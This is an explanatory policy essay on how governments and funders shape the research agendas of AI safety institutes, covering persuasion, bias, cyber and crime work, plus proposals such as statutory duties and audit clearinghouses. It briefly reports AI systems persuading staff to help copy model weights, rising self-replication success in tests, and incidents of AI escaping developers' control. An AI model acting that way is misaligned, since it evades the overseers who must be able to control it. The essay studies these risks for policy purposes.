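The study of emotional reliance followed 3,500 people for a month. Researchers adjusted how strongly each model behaved like a companion, then measured how users felt. People sought out the AI more while enjoying it less. They became most attached to moderately companionable models, not the most affectionate ones. Conversations about feelings improved people's mood at the time but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

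The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists emotional dependence as one of four priorities for its new societal resilience team in July 2025, along with overreliance on AI for critical decisions, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. In December the institute reported that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

None of this defied Peter Kyle, who had excluded bias and free speech but not persuasion. Persuasion is also easy to present as a security problem. Gausen argued that it is a step in other threats, since an AI system might persuade an employee to help it copy a model's weights. That argument would be much harder to make about bias, such as a hiring tool that scores people lower because of their surnames.

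The institute also continued to study loss of control, although the press release announcing its new name did not mention it. All four posts that the institute labelled "Control" came out between April and December 2025. From 2023 to 2025, the success rate of models in its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60%, which gave staff a good reason to keep studying the risk.

Effects on work got less attention. The institute's agenda listed threats to economic stability from a changing labour market, but its December 2025 report did not consider whether AI would soon put people out of work, or examine AI's environmental impact. According to a BBC report, *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says* (2025), the institute wanted to concentrate on effects closely linked to AI's abilities rather than more "diffuse" ones. Two months later it worked with the government's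 new Future of Work Unit to publish a pilot study on how much AI raises productivity at common workplace tasks. That partnership suggests, but doesn't prove, that the government wanted the question answered.

### What happened to the work on bias?

Bias had been a small part of the UK institute's work from the start, and staff were already shifting to other topics a year before the renaming. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes two studies. One repeated earlier research on stereotypes in AI-generated images, using newer models, and found that the images had improved in quality but were still biased.

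The other tested career advice. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers, changed only the sex or the parents' occupations, and asked a language model what each teenager should do for a living. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

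In February 2024, under a Conservative government, the institute announced that it would build on this work by concentrating on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning what AI does to people's minds and beliefs, rather than by following up this striking result. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, had just announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience, would lead the work on societal impacts. By October, the institute was describing that work as tests of whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether AI's advice is safe. None of the 97 posts on its blog between February 2024 and October 2026 has bias or discrimination in its title.

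The subject hadn't vanished completely before Kyle spoke, as the institute had invited applications for grants on the subjects it was now dropping (Fortune, 2025). Kyle's decision therefore ended little of the institute's visible research, but made it much less likely that anyone would start more. The agenda published three months later included a proposal to study whether AI advice on careers, health and relationships helps or harms users' wellbeing. That is close to the 2024 experiment, but it doesn't cover whether richer and poorer teenagers get different advice.

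### Could something other than sponsors explain the changes?

New evidence of danger best explains the rise in work on cyberattacks. Of the institute's 41 blog posts from January to October 2026, ten have "cyber" in the title, compared with none of its 56 posts from 2024 and 2025. The titles exaggerate the change, because the institute had tested hacking since 2024 and often reported it under more general titles. But models had also become better at hacking. By the time the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, two models had completed one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, and the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months.

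The first of those ten posts appeared about a year after the renaming, which also makes new evidence a more likely cause than a minister's instruction. The delay doesn't rule out an instruction, since hiring specialists and building tests takes time. Stronger support for the new-evidence explanation comes from bodies with other sponsors. In October 2026, for example, the EU's scientific panel held a special meeting on AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, while the UK institute was investigating similar incidents.

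Staff expertise helps explain the move from bias to persuasion. The institute wrote in 2024 that it had chosen risks partly by whether it had the skills in-house or could find a partner with them. A team led by a cognitive neuroscientist is likely to want to run experiments on people's beliefs. An economist or a discrimination lawyer might have taken the career-advice study in a different direction.

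Ease of measurement is a much weaker explanation for that move, because the team gave up the cheaper kind of test and kept the harder one. The career-advice test needed only small changes to a written profile. Gausen explained that persuasion depends on who the user is, how long the conversation lasts and where it takes place, so the team ran expensive trials with real people.

Ease of measurement matters more in other cases. The institute's societal resilience team picked harms that it thought it could track. People at AI developers told Reuel and colleagues that they lacked good methods for measuring most social impacts. But a lack of methods can also be an excuse. Developers used to report their models' environmental impacts in some detail, and they reported much less after the third quarter of 2023 even though they already knew how to do it.

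The UK institute's choices fit fairly well with the idea that it avoids topics other bodies already cover. The main conferences have published 1,778 fairness papers, while there is hardly any research on emotional reliance, so a new team could reasonably decide that it would learn more by studying reliance. The institute's agenda also favours work that a government-backed organisation is best placed to do. That standard still supports studying bias, because the institute can often test a model before its release and university researchers rarely can.

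Expertise, measurement and evidence also affect which risks get attention, but they aren't entirely separate from sponsorship. When a sponsor pays for cybersecurity specialists, the team gains expertise in cybersecurity, develops tests for it and soon finds new evidence of cyber danger. An analysis that controlled for these three factors would therefore underestimate the sponsor's influence.

### How a comparison could separate the causes

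Economists often test whether a change had an effect by comparing an organisation that went through it with a similar one that did not. Suppose a minister narrows one body's remit. Researchers could measure the share of its work on social harms a year before and a year after, and do the same for a similar body whose remit stayed the same.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
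| Body with the new remit | 30% | 12% | −18 points |
| Comparison body | 28% | 20% | −8 points |
| Difference | | | −10 points |

The comparison body's share fell by 8 points with no change of remit, perhaps because new models had made cyberattacks more urgent. If the first body's share would have fallen by the same amount without its remit change, it would have gone from 30% to 22%. The remit change then accounts for the other 10 points of the fall, to 12%.

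The result depends on that assumption. Suppose the first body's share had already been falling faster than the comparison body's, fast enough to add 4 points to its decline over the period. It would then have reached 18% without the remit change, which would account for only the remaining 6 points. The UK institute's turn towards persuasion in early 2024 is an earlier trend of this kind.

A suitable comparison body is also hard to find. The US centre got a new remit four months after the British renaming. Canada's institute opened only three months before the renaming, so it has almost no earlier work to measure. The bodies also influence one another. A Canadian funder might support more research on bias because Britain had stopped. If this raised the comparison body's final share from 17% to 20%, 3 of the 10 points would come from its reaction to the remit change rather than from any extra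 decline at the first body.

New evidence can also affect two bodies differently, depending on their staff. When tests show that a model can hack, an institute with many cybersecurity specialists will probably change its plans more than one with a few social scientists, regardless of what their ministers want.

Shares can mislead even when the comparison is sound. If a body produces 30 studies of social harms out of 100, then 30 out of 250 after a large budget increase, their share falls from 30% to 12% although the body has cut nothing. The totals are also often small. The UK institute published 33 blog posts in 2025, so each post made up about 3% of the total.

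The comparison is also harder to apply to the UK institute's research on bias, because its share was already close to zero and couldn't fall much. Even if Kyle's statement had stopped several researchers from proposing new studies, the comparison would find almost no effect, because the figures don't include studies that were never proposed.

### Which cases point most clearly to a sponsor?

Without a proper comparison, the evidence that a sponsor influenced a body's work is strongest when the sponsor's decision is on record, the work changed soon afterwards, the body had done little work of that kind before, and no other explanation fits as well. The table ranks eight cases by these criteria, from the strongest link to the weakest.

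| Case | Evidence for the sponsor's influence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. US centre tests Chinese models for party narratives | A White House plan asked for it, and a report followed a little over two months later | DeepSeek's popularity might have prompted some tests anyway |
| 2. US centre stops publishing | Officials reportedly ordered a pause, and publication stopped | The order is known only from press reports |
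| 3. Alan Turing Institute turns to defence | A minister's letter named the subject and mentioned funding | The institute had already begun cutting projects |
| 4. UK institute expands work on crime | A minister announced the team, and recruitment followed | Crime was already in the remit, and staff may have suggested the team |
| 5. US institute's partners told to drop "AI fairness" | A revised research agreement | There is no count of the work before and after |
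| 6. UK institute does no visible work on bias | A minister excluded the subject | There was little work to stop, and staff had moved on |
| 7. UK institute publishes more on cyberattacks | Ministers had stressed security | The models had become much better at hacking |
| 8. UK institute expands work on persuasion | No recorded instruction | Staff expertise and a lack of other research explain it well |

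The tests of Chinese models come first because an institute that was simply worried about a popular foreign model would have looked for security flaws, but might never have measured how often the model repeated the Chinese government's version of events.

It is a little less certain that Kyle caused the work on crime. The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* shows that the institute was recruiting for this work by July 2025, five months after Kyle's announcement. But The Independent noted at the time that crime was already part of the remit, so Kyle may have given a name and more staff to existing work.

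The fifth case has the most explicit wording but the least evidence of an effect. In March 2025, a revised agreement for scientists working with the US institute dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", according to a summary of the WIRED article *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. The agreement also dropped a mention of tools for tracing the origin of online content. Scientists may have abandoned projects as a result, or they may have continued the same projects under different descriptions, as some medical researchers did after the 2003 dispute in Congress.

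The British bias case could move up or down the ranking if the UK institute released its draft work programmes from before and after February 2025. If the earlier draft included a study of discrimination and the later one did not, Kyle's decision would be the likely cause. If neither draft included one, the cause was probably the choice the institute's own staff made in early 2024.

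## Which rules protect a body's choice of questions, and what do they cost?

A rule that lets an AI risk body choose its own questions gives its sponsor less say over what it studies, which is a real drawback when the sponsor is an elected government.

### Why an elected sponsor might keep control

Suppose the UK institute decided on its own to move half its testers from weapons risks to discrimination, and a terrorist then used a chatbot to plan an attack. Parliament would call the minister to explain, and voters could remove the minister but not the testers. It seems unfair to hold the minister responsible for a decision that the rules prevented them from making.

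The IEA, a British free-market think tank, made a related argument about the Climate Change Committee, which advises the UK and devolved governments on emissions. Its *Hot Air* (2021) complained that the committee had expanded its remit and become a political actor. It argued that leaders who want costly climate policies should take responsibility for them, and that departments should assess the evidence "without intermediation by an activist committee". A minister who let an AI institute choose every question could likewise blame the institute for whatever it missed.

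Sponsors also know which decisions are coming. A department that must decide in March whether to restrict a model needs an answer by then. LSE's *The role and influence of the UK's Committee on Climate Change* (2018) describes how even this independent committee combined analysis and "constant and intensive dialogue" with government and others about what was feasible. A body that never talked to its sponsor would probably answer many questions that had no bearing on upcoming decisions.

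If ministers give up the choice of questions, it passes to unelected expert directors, who have preferences too. For example, the academics who run CIFAR's programme in Canada excluded AI's environmental impact, and voters there have no obvious way to object.

### Why the body might choose better

Sponsors have reasons to avoid some answers. A government that wants people to adopt AI may not want to learn that a popular product is dangerous, and a developer has even less reason to pay for research that would show it. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) argues that impartial investigation with no limits on its scope is necessary to reveal risks and create outside pressure to address them.

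Accountability is also a reason to protect a body's choice of questions. Voters can punish a minister for ignoring a finding, but hardly for a question that nobody asked, because they don't know what the answer would have been.

Independent bodies may also look further ahead than the next election. Averchenkova et al. (2018), in *The role of independent bodies in climate governance*, credited the Climate Change Committee with bringing a long-term perspective into British climate policy and making the country's targets more credible. Britain has only one such committee, so it is hard to know how much of this would have happened without it.

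The IEA complained that the committee's public campaigning undermined its independence, which assumes that independence is worth having. The committee's admirers accept that it recommends emissions targets and Parliament sets them. Both sides could therefore agree that experts should write the findings and elected politicians should make the decisions. They disagree about who may add a question to the list, a power that a sponsor and a body can share.

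### Rules about the questions

A statutory list of duties is the most direct protection. The *Climate Change Act 2008* requires the Climate Change Committee to advise on the 2050 target and on carbon budgets, which limit emissions over five years. The committee must also report to Parliament every year on progress, so ministers can't avoid a bad report by not asking for one. In 2023, for example, it reported that it was markedly less confident than a year earlier that Britain would meet its targets from 2030 onwards.

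Ministers can still ignore the advice. Dudley (2024) studied 700 of the committee's recommendations from 2009 to 2020, including repeated ones, to find out when officials used them. Parliament can also repeal the list. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised in October 2025 to scrap the whole Act. But repeal would need a public vote in Parliament, whereas Peter Kyle changed the UK institute's remit without one.

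An own-initiative power lets a body study questions that lawmakers didn't foresee. For example, the British drugs council used its power to plan its study of safer pipes for inhaling drugs without waiting for a request from ministers. A sponsor can get round this power without refusing anything, by sending so many urgent commissions that the body has no time for its own projects.

Publishing requests and refusals makes that kind of pressure easier to see. The European Food Safety Authority must publish its reasons for refusing or changing a request, though a European Commission official can still persuade it to drop a question before the request is put in writing. AI risk bodies would benefit more from a rule requiring sponsors to publish their reasons for refusing a project. A minister who had to explain each refusal would probably refuse less often, and staff who expected that would propose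 more projects.

The US government does much less than this. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the administration's framework for evaluating frontier models would keep secret the criteria, the companies covered and the "trusted partners" who get early access. If outsiders don't know what the tests are for, they can't tell which risks the tests leave out.

### Rules about money, publication and people

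A guaranteed budget gives a body little protection if its sponsor appoints a leader who turns the money down. Since its creation after the 2008 financial crisis, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has drawn its money from the Federal Reserve, so opponents in Congress could not cut its funding through the yearly spending bills. But in February 2025 a new acting director, chosen by President Trump, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment.

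IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes minimum allocations for the US centre within existing appropriations. A minimum would protect the centre's total budget but still let its sponsor decide how the money is spent. It could also lock in a budget that is too small. IFP, another think tank, estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year for its tasks under the AI Action Plan, several times its current budget.

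A body with several sponsors can more easily survive losing one. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone at Redwood Research wrote that the organisation would be sorry to lose its official relationships with AI developers but could carry on without them. A developer would therefore struggle to pressure Redwood into avoiding a subject. Coefficient Giving, which has given Redwood $36 million, might find it easier to do so.

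Having several sponsors protects a body's agenda better than having one only if they want different things. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* suggests that government and philanthropists could both pay for independent research, which would cover bias in data and threats to reliable information as well as national security. A foundation might keep paying for work on bias after a government had lost interest, but the researchers would have to spend more time applying for grants and reporting to funders.

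The Climate Change Committee must also publish its advice on targets and carbon budgets as soon as reasonably practicable after giving it. Under a similar duty, the US centre could not have stopped all its public reports in June 2026 just because officials asked. The duty would need an exception for details that help attackers, and a sponsor could apply that exception too broadly. The sponsor could also avoid publication by sending sensitive questions to a security agency that has no duty to publish, or by asking for advice informally.

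Appointments outside ministers' control are rarer. Britain's chief public auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, runs the National Audit Office and decides which areas of government spending it examines. The prime minister can propose a candidate only with the agreement of the chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, and the House of Commons then votes. The auditor serves a single ten-year term that only a vote of both Houses can end early, so no minister can replace the auditor after an embarrassing report. By contrast, the US Commerce Department replaced its choice to lead the US centre within days.

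The law bars the auditor from questioning the merits of government policy, so a minister can keep some questions off limits by calling them policy. A long term of office also has drawbacks. A director who understood the AI models of 2026 very well might be badly out of date by 2036, and Parliament would find it hard to remove one who was merely mediocre.

### Reserving a fifth of the tests

A sponsor could instead control most of the work programme and give up a fixed share. Suppose a body can run 100 tests, and a rule reserves 20 of them for a risk the sponsor did not choose. Each risk involves a failure that appears in 2% of trials.

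| How the body divides its tests | Chance of finding the failure the sponsor cares about | Chance of finding the other failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on the sponsor's risk | 87% | 0% |
| 80 on the sponsor's risk, 20 on the other | 80% | 33% |

The reserve lowers the chance of finding the sponsor's failure by about 7 percentage points and raises the chance of finding the other by 33. The gain is larger because a body that has run 80 trials has probably found the sponsor's failure already, so another 20 add little. If the two failures are equally likely to exist, the reserve is worth having unless missing the sponsor's failure would do more than about five times as much harm as missing the other.

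The case for reserving tests is weaker when failures are rare. If each failure appears in only 0.1% of trials, the chance of finding the one the sponsor worries about falls from 9.5% to 7.7%, and the chance of finding the other rises from 0 to 2%. The loss and the gain are nearly equal, so a sponsor who thought its own risk even slightly worse would have a sound reason to refuse.

Even in the first case, the 20 reserved tests would miss a failure two times out of three, so finding none would be weak evidence that none exists.

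Staff might also waste the reserve by using it on something the sponsor already likes. A director who hoped for a second term could use the 20 tests on another kind of cyberattack and describe it as a new subject. This would be harder if the reserve had to go to a category of risk that the sponsor's commissions don't cover, as long as the body published lists of both the commissioned tests and the reserve tests.

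### A clearinghouse for AI audits

Private evaluators have a different problem, because the company they test often chooses them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits. Each company will hire its own auditor, so it can presumably pick one whose interests suit it. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, records earlier warnings that auditors can become captured by the companies that hire them.

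The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms that meet minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to fund the system but would not choose their own auditors, so auditors would have less reason to please any one developer.

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the memo, want private auditors to do the testing under government oversight. They prefer this to relying on an independent federal agency because they think the Supreme Court has weakened such agencies. They cite *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, a case about President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. They expect politicians to gain influence over agencies.

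But their own argument weakens the case for part of the plan. If presidents can now control federal agencies more closely, they may also be able to control a federal clearinghouse. An administration could accredit auditors to look for Chinese propaganda and set no standard for discrimination.

The opt-in fee is another weakness. A company that expected an unwelcome audit could stay out of the scheme, and a clearinghouse that feared losing its largest contributors might avoid subjects they disliked. A compulsory fee would remove that threat, but Congress would have to impose it.

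Developers might have good reasons besides self-interest to object to losing the choice of auditor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that developers may bring in assessors when, and in as much depth as, is most likely to give useful results, taking the assessors' qualifications into account. A company could fairly complain if the clearinghouse sent software specialists to judge a biological risk. Keeping a separate list of auditors for each specialism would mostly solve this, though somebody would have to decide which specialisms to include.

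That decision matters because neutral assignment determines who does an audit but not what it covers. A clearinghouse could assign every auditor fairly and never order a test for bias. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

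In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose giving a similar job to a non-profit, which would keep it further from the president. AI companies would pay into a shared fund, perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, or $30 million for a company investing $60 billion. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, move them to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the first money, and they would let industry help define which test methods count. Companies could therefore lose control of individual assessors but keep considerable influence over what gets assessed.

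Other plans more openly let government choose the subjects. In the licensing model that fathomai's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes, government sets safety standards and companies opt in to checks by competing private organisations. The California Assembly's analysis of a state bill, SB 813, describes a new commission that would write the standards and criteria for AI auditors. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested a government-funded laboratory independent of commercial interests, but the title of its proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, indicates that the laboratory would serve the administration's priorities.

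### When a law protects a narrow agenda

A law can also protect what a sponsor left out. A new commerce secretary could now add discrimination or loss of control to the US centre's remit with an announcement. H.R. 9363 names neither, so if it became law, staff who preferred security work could reply to the secretary that Congress had given them other priorities.

The U.S. Senate bill *S. 3952* (2026), which has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, would also establish the centre in law. According to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would keep testing voluntary and require reports and audits from the Government Accountability Office and an inspector general. Such audits might reveal that the centre had neglected one of its duties, but they probably wouldn't reveal that it should have been given more.

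Laws about bias can be too narrow as well. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring employers to get independent audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology says the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Auditors must compare a tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. A tool could reject nearly every applicant over 50 and still pass, and the employer could show the audit to anyone who complained.

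Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring a body to cover a few subjects and letting it add others, much as the 1971 Act does for the drugs council. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement about which AI risks matter most or how they might arise, which is a good reason to keep the compulsory list short and set a date to review it.
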